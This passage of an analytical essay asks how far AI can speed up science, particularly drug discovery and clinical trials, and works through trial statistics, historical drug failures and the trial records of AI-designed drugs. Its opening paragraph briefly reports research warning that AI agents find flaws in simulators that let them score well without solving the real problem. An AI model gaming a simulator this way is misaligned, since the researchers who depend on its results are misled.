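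AI can make that problem worse. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind warn that AI agents are particularly good at finding flaws in a simulator that let them score well without solving the real problem. A simulator's errors can mislead even when no agent exploits them. If a slightly inaccurate program ranks a million compounds, it has probably overrated the one at the top. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend using simulations as filters to decide which experiments are worth doing, as OpenAI's protein experiment did.

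They are equally cautious about replacing experiments with old data. Hospital records may show that patients who took a certain drug lived longer, but doctors may have given it mainly to healthier patients. To separate cause from correlation, researchers need either an experiment or assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

### Can robots and better instruments remove the bottleneck?

The optimists' best reply is that laboratories have already become much faster at some things. An international project took 13 years and about $3 billion to read the first human genome. A machine now reads one in about a day for several hundred dollars. Almost anyone extrapolating from the laboratories of 1990 would have greatly underestimated how fast biology would become. AI could help invent the next instrument that speeds up research this way.

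Parallel experiments help too, sometimes even where the work looks sequential. Suppose one compound in a collection of 1,000 kills a bacterium. A biologist could test half of the collection, then half of whichever half contains that compound, and find it after ten rounds. Or she could number the compounds in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepare ten mixtures, the first with every compound whose first digit is 1, the second with every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. The mixtures that kill the bacterium show which digits of the compound's number are 1. She can test all ten mixtures at once, so better planning alone cuts the search from ten rounds to one.

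The trick works only when the biologist can write down all ten tests before she sees any result, and often she can't. A protein 300 amino acids long has 5,700 possible single changes, because each position could hold any of 19 other amino acids. If the best version needs five changes, it is one of about 5 × 10^16 combinations, far too many to make. A laboratory can instead test all 5,700 single changes, keep the best, and repeat this four more times. This takes only about 28,500 tests, provided each change helps by itself, but each round has to wait for the one before.

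At 12 days a round, those five rounds take 60 days, while the faster laboratory described earlier needs 15. If each round includes the mouse study, the totals rise to 410 and 365 days. AI could save more time by reducing the number of rounds, for instance by predicting which changes work well together. Three rounds with mice would take the faster laboratory 219 days. That gain is substantial but far smaller than the one in mathematics, and it depends on predictions that only more experiments can improve.

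Robots also have problems that software does not. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, compare AI systems that improve themselves by rewriting code with robots that learn from physical practice. A developer can usually undo a change that makes a program worse, but a robot's gripper wears out, its calibration drifts, and restoring its software does not mend an object it has broken. The sensors used to check whether the robot succeeded can also be wrong, and the robot may then learn the mistake. Luo and colleagues found studies in which robots improved at their tasks and others in which robots improved the way they learn, but none that had isolated a gain from recursive self-improvement.

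More robots and laboratories would ease the bottleneck, but someone has to pay for them. Tomašev and colleagues expect that without heavy investment, easily generated ideas will add to the backlog waiting for laboratory tests. Some materials are also scarce, including the rare earth elements in powerful magnets.

Other delays come from the thing under study. A laboratory mouse lives for two or three years, so a test of whether a drug extends its life takes about that long, however many mice the laboratory has. Researchers could look for an early sign of slower ageing, but they would have to follow some mice until they die to find out whether that sign predicts a longer life.

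Particle physicists can wait years for their equipment. CERN, the European physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and recorded its first collisions in 2009, even though it reused an existing tunnel. The machine needed 1,232 main bending magnets, each about 15 metres long, and engineers had to test each one at close to absolute zero. Better planning and robotic factories might have saved several of those 15 years.

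## What do human trials find out that drug design does not?

Human trials take longer than any other part of drug development, and people who expect a great deal from AI disagree about why. Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug, he writes, adds a few months of life and has serious side effects. Researchers therefore need huge studies to measure the benefit, and regulators face a difficult decision. A drug that worked really well would get through trials much faster. He also blames bureaucracy for some of the delay.

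Amodei returned to the subject in February 2026, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. When Patel remarked that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work, Amodei replied that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast." He also worried that AI would discover more drugs than the approval system could handle.

The geneticist Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials faster and cheaper, critiqued the exchange in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). She quotes Amodei as suggesting that trials will take one year, but in the published transcript Patel says "suppose it takes a year", not Amodei. The figure is still close to Amodei's view. In his 2024 essay, he mentions about a year from start to finish for a drug, with the COVID-19 vaccines as the model.

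Teslo objects that a drug's chance of success is separate from how long its trial takes. AI that designs better molecules may raise the chance of success, but it does not recruit 1,000 patients at ten hospitals, ship refrigerated vials between states or make a disease progress faster. Even a drug that everyone expects to work still has to show a benefit on some endpoint.

She is right that the two are separate, but Amodei's argument depends on the size of the drug's effect. A small trial is enough to show that a drug works if it cures nearly everyone, however unlikely that seemed beforehand. If a drug helps only slightly, it may take a vast trial to show the benefit, even when the drug was almost certain to work. If AI only gets better at picking drugs that work, and their effects stay as modest as usual, fewer trials will fail but each will take as long as before. Amodei's argument requires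 AI to find drugs that work much better than today's.

### How far can a large effect shrink a trial?

Statisticians often measure an effect by taking the difference between the average results in the two groups and dividing it by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. Suppose blood pressure has a standard deviation of 15 points. A drug that lowers it by 3 points more than a placebo has an effect size of 0.2, and one that lowers it by 12 points more has an effect size of 0.8. The usual rule for planning a trial is

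people per group ≈ 16 / (effect size)²

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm from a useless drug at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Without the rounding, the rule gives these numbers:

| Effect size | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,568 |
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.8 | 25 |

Doubling a drug's effect size cuts the number of people a trial needs to a quarter, which can save a lot of time. Suppose a company takes 16 months, about the 2025 average, to recruit 784 people for a drug with an effect size of 0.2, and then follows the last of them for a year, so the trial takes 28 months. At an effect size of 0.8, the company needs only 50 people. At the same rate, it could recruit them in about a month, and the trial would take 13 months. So Teslo's two quantities are less independent than she suggests,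 at least when AI improves drugs by making them stronger. But 12 of those 13 months are follow-up, so a still larger effect would save almost no more time.

Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, is one of the best examples for Amodei's argument. It blocks a single abnormal protein that drives the disease. Brian Druker and colleagues treated their first patient in June 1998, and blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took at least 300 milligrams a day. The FDA approved the drug in May 2001, less than three years after the first dose, compared with a typical nine or ten years. It based the approval on blood and bone-marrow results, before anyone knew how long the patients would live. But few common diseases depend so heavily on one protein, and even imatinib took nearly three times as long as the one year that Patel and Amodei have in mind.

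### Rare harms need large numbers

The rule above covers only benefits. If a side effect strikes one person in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to *n* people has a (1 − 1/10,000)^*n* chance of including no cases. That chance falls to 5% when *n* reaches about 30,000. In general, if a side effect strikes one person in *k*, a trial needs about 3*k* people on the drug to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. A harm that affects one person in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 people.

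This calculation doesn't depend on how well the drug works. A company could prove the benefit of a very effective drug with 25 patients per group and still know very little about its dangers. With 25 people on the drug, the company would have a 95% chance of seeing a side effect only if it affected at least one person in nine.

A trial that finds only one or two cases of a side effect can't estimate its rate precisely either. *Five Years of Denosumab Exposure in Women With Postmenopausal Osteoporosis* describes the extension of a large trial, in which 2,207 women switched from placebo to the bone drug denosumab. Over two years, two of them had problems that reviewers judged consistent with osteonecrosis of the jaw, a condition in which part of the jawbone dies. That count is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 300 and one in 9,000.

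Dying jawbone is unusual enough to make doctors suspect the drug, but common illnesses are much harder to trace to a drug. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack anyway and a drug raises this to 1.01%. That is also one extra case in 10,000, and a trial would need nearly 16 million people per group to detect it reliably.

Regulators already approve drugs without knowing their rarest harms and rely on doctors to report problems afterwards, so the search for one-in-10,000 side effects is not why trials take as long as they do. For drugs taken for years to treat conditions that are not life-threatening, under international guidelines, about 1,500 people should generally have taken the drug before approval, at least 100 of them for a year. Testing such a drug therefore takes at least about a year, however well it works.

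Amodei's argument is strongest for deadly diseases that have no good treatment, and weakest for prevention. A pancreatic cancer patient with months to live would accept a small unknown risk for a cure, so the minimum makes less sense there. It makes more sense for a pill that millions of healthy people might take to prevent heart disease, because most of them would never have become ill even without it.

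### The case of osteoporosis

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Osteoporosis has an unusually good animal model. When researchers remove a rat's ovaries, the rat loses bone much as a woman does after menopause, and drugs that protect the rat tend to work in women too. Teslo reports that 83.7% of Phase III trials in osteoporosis succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases.

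Figures from the data firm GlobalData partly support hers. Pharmaceutical Technology quotes a success rate of 83% for postmenopausal osteoporosis, although another of its reports gives 67% for osteoporosis in general. Tests in rats probably don't explain all of this success, because companies also measure bone density in women during Phase II and can drop a weak drug before the expensive trial begins.

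Osteoporosis has good preclinical models, but they have not been enough to produce many new drugs. Teslo counts only two candidates in late-stage development. A Phase III osteoporosis trial typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. The trials have to be this large because fractures are rare and many depend on a bad fall as well as weak bones.

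Teslo concludes that the cost of proof drove investors away. She also cites a 2015 study by Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams of cancer research. The FDA based about 92% of blood cancer approvals on quick surrogate endpoints, compared with about half for solid tumours. Blood cancers also attracted 112% more private research money. The economists estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner would raise investment by 7 to 23%. If they are right, AI that improves drug design while trials stay slow will bring more new treatments for diseases with quick endpoints than for ageing and other slow conditions.

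The cost of trials can't fully explain the lack of new osteoporosis drugs, though. IFP's *Proxy Praxis*, a longer case study by Teslo, reports that fewer than 15% of patients who break a bone get any drug for it. The newest treatment, romosozumab, has reached few patients because it is expensive, has to be injected and carries a warning about heart risks. Older drugs are also cheap. A company might hesitate to enter that market even if trials cost half as much.

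### What would a perfect osteoporosis drug need?

The history of odanacatib, a bone drug from Merck, can be used to test both sides of the argument. Merck gave the drug or a placebo to 16,071 women at 388 clinics in 40 countries. The drug was effective against fractures. Over about three years, X-rays showed new spinal fractures in 7.8% of the placebo group and 3.7% of the odanacatib group. Hip fractures occurred in 1.6% of the placebo group and 0.8% of the odanacatib group.

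But odanacatib also seemed to cause strokes. Over a typical follow-up of four years, including an extension of the trial, 2.3% of the women on the drug had a stroke, compared with 1.7% on placebo. With about 8,000 women in each group, the odanacatib group had 50 more strokes and 76 fewer broken hips. Merck gave up on the drug after 12 years of work and about $1.6 billion in today's money.

The next table shows how large a trial would need to be, based on these results, to have an 80% chance of detecting each effect.

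| What the trial has to detect | Women per group | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal fractures cut by about half, as with odanacatib | 500 | 3 years |
| Hip fractures cut by about half, as with odanacatib | 3,300 | 3 years |
| A perfect drug that prevents every spinal fracture | 100 | 3 years |
| A perfect drug that prevents every hip fracture | 500 | 3 years |
| Strokes raised from 1.7% to 2.3% | 8,100 | 4 years |

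Even Teslo's example supports Amodei on benefits. A trial of a perfect drug would need 100 women per group to prove that it prevents spinal fractures. If the drug acted at once, a company could enrol 300 per group and finish in a year. Trials comparing it with an existing drug would have to be larger, because fewer women in the control group would break bones.

The last row does not depend on how much the drug helps bones. Merck needed about 8,100 women per group to have a good chance of detecting the extra strokes, and it had almost exactly that many. Its Phase II trial was far too small to detect them. *Odanacatib, a New Drug for the Treatment of Osteoporosis* reports that the trial divided 399 women among five groups, and that the highest dose raised spinal bone density by 5.7% over two years. With about 80 women on that dose, the expected number of extra strokes was well below one.

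The same arithmetic makes shorter trials look less attractive. The FDA (2025) now accepts a two-year rise in hip bone density as a trial endpoint in place of fractures, which should allow trials with 500 to 1,000 patients. A trial of that size would have shown that odanacatib builds bone, but it would very probably have missed the increase in strokes, since 500 women taking the drug for two years would have had only one or two extra strokes.

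Enrolling more patients can help a trial detect rare events, but it does not shorten the wait for a disease that develops slowly. If a drug prevents damage that takes ten years to cause symptoms, a one-year trial with 100,000 patients will reveal little more about symptoms than one with 1,000. Teslo considers ageing the extreme case, because a trial of whether a drug extends healthy life might have to run for decades. Amodei agrees that ageing is a special problem. He thinks the most important missing tool may be a reliable biological marker of ageing, one that a drug could improve only by slowing ageing.

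### Three drugs that should have worked

Researchers have good reasons to distrust both markers and plausible mechanisms. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives.

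CAST's researchers first gave patients the drugs and kept only those whose extra heartbeats went away. They then assigned 755 of them to encainide or flecainide and 743 to placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 people on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 on placebo (3.5%). The researchers stopped giving the two drugs in 1989. With only 100 patients per group, the same death rates would have meant about eight deaths on the drugs and three or four on placebo, a difference that could easily be chance.

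The case for torcetrapib was equally reasonable. People with more HDL, often called "good cholesterol," have fewer heart attacks, and Pfizer's drug raised HDL by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. The company enrolled 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. All took a statin, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL, the "bad" kind, by 25%. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006 because more people were dying on the drug. There were 93 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib, compared with 59 among those taking the statin alone.

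The German company TeGenero developed the antibody TGN1412 to switch on immune cells that might calm autoimmune disease. In March 2006, doctors in London gave six healthy men one five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in monkeys, and gave two others a placebo. Within about 90 minutes, the six men began to react as their immune systems released large amounts of inflammatory signals. All six suffered failure of several organs. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

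### Would better biological models have predicted these failures?

The reaction to the antibody TGN1412 could probably have been predicted. TGN1412 binds a molecule that the immune cells responsible for the reaction carry in humans but not in monkeys. Scientists later reproduced the reaction in a dish by fixing the antibody to a surface before adding human cells. A system with a thorough knowledge of both species might have spotted the difference, or at least proposed the test. The doctors began a new infusion about every ten minutes. They could have limited the damage without any new knowledge of biology by treating one man and waiting a day before treating the next.

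Torcetrapib is a mixed case. It raised blood pressure by about 5 points and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. In later studies, it also raised blood pressure in animals that naturally lack the protein it was meant to block, so the harm came from the molecule itself and not from blocking that protein. Tests on adrenal cells could have revealed this harm, and better chemistry could have avoided it.

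Eli Lilly's evacetrapib blocks the same protein without the effect on blood pressure that made torcetrapib fail, but it did not help patients either. In a trial of 12,092 patients, it raised HDL by more than 130%, yet 12.9% of those on the drug had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 12.8% on placebo. The problem was the belief that raising HDL protects the heart. In 2012, geneticists found that people born with a gene variant that raises HDL have no fewer heart attacks than anyone else. Pfizer might have skipped its torcetrapib trial if it had known this earlier, but the geneticists needed data from about 116,000 people to find it out.

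The result of CAST would have been harder to predict. The drugs slow electrical signals in the heart, and around a scar a slowed signal can travel in a circle and set off a deadly rhythm. In 2011 a team led by Colleen Clancy built a computer model of heart tissue in which flecainide provoked dangerous rhythms. That is encouraging for drug simulation, but the team already knew of the danger, which CAST had shown two decades earlier. The drugs could also have prevented some deaths while causing others, so a model useful to a doctor in 1986 would have had to estimate both numbers in hearts with many different patterns of damage.

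Odanacatib shows most clearly how a well-designed drug can fail. It blocks cathepsin K, an enzyme that dissolves bone. *From disease to treatment* reports that an earlier drug of this type, relacatib, also blocked related enzymes, while another, balicatib, built up in the wrong cells. Odanacatib avoided both problems, and early human studies found no sign of unintended effects. But cathepsin K also works in blood vessel walls, and *Beyond resorption-driven coupling* connects the strokes in the trial with that role. That explanation fits MDedge's report that almost all the strokes came from blocked arteries rather than bleeding.

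Scientists knew before the trial that vessel walls contain the enzyme, but not whether blocking it would raise or lower the risk of stroke. Mice bred without cathepsin K had developed smaller, more fibrous deposits in their arteries, which suggested that the drug might protect the heart. A better model would have had to predict the direction of the effect on strokes and also its size, because a drug that prevents hip fractures can be worth a very small risk of stroke.

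An animal model that works very well for one organ can also mislead researchers about another. Rats without ovaries predict bone loss well, and when scientists caused strokes in these rats, a hormone-like drug called tibolone reduced the brain damage. But *Effects of Tibolone on the Central Nervous System* reports that in 2006 researchers halted treatment in a trial of 4,538 women with osteoporosis because the drug raised the risk of stroke. The rat experiment measured only the damage after a stroke, so it could not show whether the drug would cause one.

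Some past failures would not get as far today. Fluoride, for example, made bones denser but also more brittle, and did not prevent fractures. IFP argues that the animal tests of bone strength now required before human trials would have stopped it. But warning signs are easy to find after a drug has failed. A model that rejected every drug whose target also occurs in blood vessels would have rejected odanacatib, but also many useful medicines.

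### Trials that validate and trials that teach

According to Teslo, researchers use large Phase III trials mainly for validation and small early trials mainly to learn how a drug behaves in people and how the disease responds. She argues that AI will need many more of these early trials, since today's systems learn about drugs mostly from cells and animals. Better predictions require more human data, which researchers can collect only as fast as they can run trials.

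One reader who replied to her at Asimov Press thinks she has the wrong kind of AI in mind. The reader argues that an AI system as capable as the best scientists could invent quicker ways to get the data it needs, such as lab-grown organs or accurate simulations. If a cure worked in a test system 100 times faster than a trial, and such results had carried over to humans 99% of the time, the trial might take only a couple of years. The reader adds that nobody would insist on 15 years of follow-up if every patient were perfectly healthy after a few months.

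This is a fair reply to anyone who treats present methods as permanent, but 99% accuracy would be hard to verify. To be reasonably sure that a test system is wrong no more than 1% of the time, researchers would need to see about 300 correct predictions in a row. They could use drugs whose trials have already finished, if companies shared their failures and the AI had not seen the results. Even a perfect record on 300 familiar drugs would offer less assurance about a drug that worked in a completely new way, the kind Amodei most hopes for.

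A rapid recovery does not rule out later harm either. Around 2000, doctors in Paris and London began treating boys born without a working immune system. They took cells from the boys' bone marrow, used a virus to insert a healthy copy of the faulty gene, and put the cells back. Most of the boys developed a working immune system within months, and many went home and lived ordinary lives. Between two and six years after treatment, five of the 20 developed leukaemia, and one of them died.

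These were small early trials, the kind that Teslo expects to be quick, but their most important result took years to appear. Researchers found that the virus had inserted itself beside genes that control cell growth and switched them on. They then built a virus without the part that switched on these genes, and had to follow a new group of children for years to find out whether it was safer.

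## How have AI-designed drugs done in human trials?

AI can pick a protein for a drug to act on, design the molecule that acts on it, or suggest a new disease for an existing drug. Companies call drugs "AI-discovered" in all of these cases, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) notes that there is no agreed minimum for how much of the work AI has to do.

Whether the FDA has ever approved such a drug depends on the definition. In February 2020 the British company BenevolentAI searched for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, using software that links findings from the medical literature, and chose baricitinib, an arthritis pill. The FDA authorised emergency use that November and gave it full approval for COVID-19 in May 2022. Baricitinib counts as a success if the definition includes new uses for existing drugs. People who say that the FDA has yet to approve an AI-discovered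 drug mean a new molecule, which takes much longer to test because nobody has taken it before.

### Success rates by phase

Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, most of them at the Boston Consulting Group, published the best-known count of trial results for AI-discovered drugs in 2024. Their paper, *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development*, reports that 24 AI-discovered molecules had finished Phase I by December 2023 and 21 had succeeded, a rate of 88% compared with a historical range of 40–65%. Of the ten that had finished Phase II, four had succeeded, which is about the usual rate.

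Luck alone probably doesn't explain the Phase I result. If the true pass rate were 65%, the top of the historical range, 21 or more successes out of 24 would happen only about 1% of the time. The Phase II figure is much less informative, because four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 12% to 74%. Researchers would need Phase II results for about 115 AI-discovered drugs to tell a true rate of 40% from the 28% that Norstella gives for all drugs. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that only 75 entered human trials of any phase between 2015 and 2023.

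Phase I mostly tests the molecule itself. Chemists have plenty of data on how well people absorb and tolerate different molecules, so they can train software to improve those properties. Success in Phase II also depends on the target. A well-made molecule won't help patients if it acts on the wrong target, as happened with evacetrapib.

But AI may not deserve all the credit for the Phase I results. Andreas Bender and colleagues, cited in the same review of cancer drug discovery, object that most AI programmes pursue established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Existing drugs repurposed for new uses are also unlikely to fail a first safety test, because people have already taken them. These drugs made up most of the AI pipeline before 2020 and still accounted for around 15% of it in 2023.

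*IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) gives the newest figures, comparing AI programmes at small drug companies with other programmes at companies of similar size. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes passed Phase I, a substantially higher share than among the other programmes. In Phase II they did about as well as the others, and too few had finished Phase III to analyse. Roland reasons that if AI were only hurrying weak drugs into trials, more of them would have failed in Phase II.

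That argument is sensible, and IQVIA also checked that each programme really used AI instead of relying on companies' own claims. But the checks left a fairly small group of programmes, most of which used AI to design a molecule for a known target, so Bender's objection still applies. A small company that has raised money on the promise of AI also has a strong reason to take its main drug into Phase II, whereas a large company with 50 other candidates might drop the same drug.

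If the 75% is right and AI drugs then succeed at Norstella's average rates in the later stages, about 11 of every 100 entering Phase I would reach the market, instead of about seven. Drug companies would get more approvals from the same number of attempts, but no successful drug would reach patients sooner. Roland found that success rates across the industry were unchanged from the year before and that development took longer.

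Raising the Phase I success rate from 75% to 100% would increase approvals by only a third, while Phase II has far more room for improvement. David Shaywitz writes in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that he and his co-authors, including Bender, modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success across drug development, and that better success around Phase II mattered most. Much AI work nevertheless goes into finding molecules, where good data are plentiful. Shaywitz and his co-authors call the evidence of clinically relevant impact from AI "disappointingly limited."

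### Rentosertib: a new target and a new molecule

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is an unusually complete test of AI drug design because AI chose both the target and the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Insilico's software analysed data from patients' tissue and identified TNIK, a protein involved in scarring, as the target. A second program then generated molecules to block it.

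After a Phase I trial in 78 healthy volunteers, Insilico tested the drug in 71 patients at 21 sites in China. Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements* reports that patients took one of three doses or a placebo for three months. The main endpoint was safety, but researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can force out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 on placebo, according to results published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025.

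Only 18 patients took that dose, and 17 took the placebo. The groups differed by about 119 millilitres, but the published margins of error imply that the true effect could range from a loss of 11 millilitres to a gain of 248. The result justifies a larger trial but doesn't show that the drug works.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received rentosertib in a Phase III trial. The company calls this the world's first Phase III trial of a drug driven by generative AI, though that seems to leave out GB-0895, the asthma antibody that Generate:Biomedicines optimised with AI.

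Bristol Myers Squibb tested a competing drug, admilparant, in a larger trial of about 1,255 people with the same lung disease. Admilparant has a different target from rentosertib. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that after 52 weeks the 60-milligram dose had a significant benefit over placebo, but the 120-milligram dose did not. Rentosertib's apparent benefit grew with the dose, which is often a good sign, but with groups of 18 the pattern could easily disappear in Phase III.

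### Zasocitinib: a better molecule for a known target

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has the strongest results of any drug commonly called AI-designed. It blocks TYK2, a protein that carries immune signals. Biologists knew of this target without AI, and Bristol Myers Squibb already sells a drug for it, Sotyktu. The American company Nimbus designed zasocitinib with physics-based simulation and machine learning, then sold it to the Japanese drug maker Takeda. World Pharma Today's *AI crafted pill succeeds trials of plaque psoriasis patients* treats it as an AI drug, while AIAIAI.FYI lists that status as disputed.

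Takeda announced in December 2025 that zasocitinib had succeeded in two Phase III trials. In a separate trial against Sotyktu, an older drug, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 14% on Sotyktu, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Both drugs block the same protein, so this is good evidence that a better molecule can help patients more, though some of the difference may come from the choice of dose.

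Detecting a difference as large as 35% against 14% takes only about 62 patients per group, but Takeda collected Phase III results from nearly 3,000 people. The extra patients allowed other comparisons and showed side effects much more clearly. Amodei's argument about highly effective drugs therefore holds here for proving benefit, but the whole programme was still large.

### Drugs that failed or that companies dropped

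Recursion, an American company, built its early reputation on software that compares images of cells. Its founders had found REC-994 by screening about 2,100 known compounds for ones that made cells affected by cerebral cavernous malformation look healthier. In this disease, clusters of weak blood vessels in the brain can leak.

In a Phase II trial, 62 patients took one of two doses of REC-994 or a placebo for a year. The drug seemed safe. Scans showed the clusters had shrunk in half of the patients on the higher dose and in 28% of those on placebo, a difference of only four or five people. Patients did not clearly feel or function better, and the trend on the scans did not last in longer follow-up. Recursion abandoned the drug in May 2025, one of three programmes it cut, according to IntuitionLabs, a vendor of AI services.

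The drug had made cells look healthier in a dish. Recursion's software may have analyzed the images of those cells accurately, but the images were a poor predictor of how much patients would benefit.

Verge Genomics used AI to find a target for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the company's drug, VRG50635, did not get beyond an early trial. Researchers have had very little success against ALS by any method, so one failure is weak evidence against AI. *AI in Drug Discovery* also counts a cancer drug from Exscientia, a British company, among the field's setbacks. The drug had not itself failed, but Exscientia stopped work on it after a competitor's results suggested that drugs of that type had little effect. Better drug design could not have changed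 those results, because the competitor's trial had tested the biological idea behind this type of drug.

### How much time did AI save?

The savings are easiest to see before the first human dose, as the dates for five programmes show.

| Drug | Contribution of AI or simulation | Before the first human dose | In human trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Target and molecule | About 2.5 years, including 18 months to find the target and choose a molecule | Almost five years from the first volunteer to the first Phase III patient |
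| DSP-1181, for obsessive-compulsive disorder | Molecule | Less than a year to find the molecule | Dropped after Phase I |
| Zasocitinib | Molecule | No clear comparison available | About two years for the main Phase III trials |
| REC-994 | New use for a known compound | Little design needed | About three years from the start of Phase II to cancellation |
| Baricitinib for COVID-19 | New use for a drug already on sale | No design needed | Nine months from the idea to emergency use |

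*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* gives the 18-month figure for rentosertib, and *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* puts the usual time for this work at four to five years. If that comparison is fair, AI saved about three years. There is no sign of a similar saving afterwards. Phase IIa treatment lasted only 12 weeks, but nearly two years passed between the 2024 results and the first Phase III dose, a kind of delay that software for designing molecules cannot shorten.

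DSP-1181 shows that saving time in drug design can bring little benefit. Exscientia and the Japanese company Sumitomo designed it in under a year, and it became one of the first AI-designed molecules tested in people. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that development stopped after Phase I even though the drug had a good safety record. DSP-1181 passed Phase I if passing means that the drug was safe, but not if it means that development continued, so the Phase I pass rate also depends on which definition is used.

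Repurposing baricitinib for COVID-19 was quick because doctors already knew a good deal about its safety and factories already made it. Researchers could also see within weeks whether it helped patients. AI can help find more of these opportunities, but only where a suitable drug already exists.

Claims about time saved need some caution. In an early demonstration, an AI model designed molecules to block a protein called DDR1 within weeks. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* relays the criticism that this timeline left out the work of building the model, which relied on a lot of existing knowledge about DDR1. More recently, Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* reports, from a survey of 80 people in the drug industry by the investment bank TD Cowen, that AI was cutting preclinical time and cost by as much as 70%. For a drug that would otherwise spend four years in preclinical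 work and ten in trials, even that maximum would save only 2.8 years out of 14, or 20%.

Better software does not always lead to an early first trial either. Isomorphic Labs has some of the most advanced design tools in the industry, but its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, moved the target for its first trials from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026.

### Why is there still no approved drug?

As of 18 November 2026, the FDA had not approved any new molecule that the tracker AIAIAI.FYI counts as AI-discovered. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 new drugs approved by 9 October, and neither zasocitinib nor rentosertib is among them. The FDA is due to decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027.

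Lirafugratinib, which the FDA approved on 23 September for a cancer of the bile ducts, is a borderline case on that list. Relay Therapeutics designed it using long simulations of how the target protein moves, and Patsnap Synapse's *Relay and Elevar Therapeutics Announce Global License Agreement for Lirafugratinib* describes the company's approach as a mix of computational and experimental methods. Trackers do not usually call it an AI drug, but anyone who counts zasocitinib because of its simulations has the same reason to count lirafugratinib. The drug took six years to get from its first patient to approval, even though the trial measured tumour shrinkage, a fairly quick endpoint.

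The lack of approvals is weak evidence against AI. Jayatunga and colleagues counted 17 AI-discovered molecules in human trials in 2020. If each had the usual one-in-fifteen chance of approval, there would be about a 31% chance of no approvals, even if all 17 had finished development by now. If AI had doubled the odds of approval, the chance of no approvals would be 9%. But human trials typically take nine or ten years, so many of the 17 cannot have finished, and even a large improvement from AI might not have produced an approval yet.

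These trial results also come from older technology. Insilico had chosen the molecule that became rentosertib by early 2021, before Google DeepMind released its large public database of AlphaFold predictions and well over a year before ChatGPT came out. Recursion's founders identified REC-994 using image analysis from the early 2010s. Neither result can show how well the models of late 2026 could design a drug.

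People who expect rapid progress can fairly discount the old failures, but they still have to account for the delay. A company that started today with the best available AI and kept to rentosertib's schedule would treat its first Phase III patient in early 2034.

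## Can simulation, earlier endpoints or new rules shorten trials?

A trial takes much longer than the treatment it tests, because the company also has to sign contracts with hospitals, find patients, analyse the results and wait for a regulator to read them. The trial in the earlier example needs 784 people, takes 16 months to recruit them and follows the last one for a year. The table also lists the other steps, with estimates of how much shorter each might become.

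| Part of the trial | Months now | Months with shortcuts | Source of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up and paperwork | 5 | 3 | Hospitals meet a 90-day target |
| Recruitment | 16 | 8 | AI speeds up enrolment, and simulated controls reduce the number of patients |
| Follow-up of the last patient | 12 | 12 | None, unless an earlier endpoint will do |
| Analysis and application | 6 | 3 | Software drafts the documents |
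| FDA review | 12 | 2 | The agency makes the drug a top priority |
| Total | 51 | 28 | |

These figures are rough, and few trials would get every shortcut. A trial that did would take 45% less time, and the year of follow-up would make up 43% of the total instead of 24%.

### Start-up and paperwork

Hospitals can take well over 160 days to open a trial, although the National Cancer Institute recommends 90, according to *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a reform plan from the US Department of Health and Human Services. Budget and contract negotiations cause much of the delay. In trials without federal funding, each hospital's ethics board may also review the same trial plan separately, so the FDA is considering a rule that would require one board to review it for all the hospitals.

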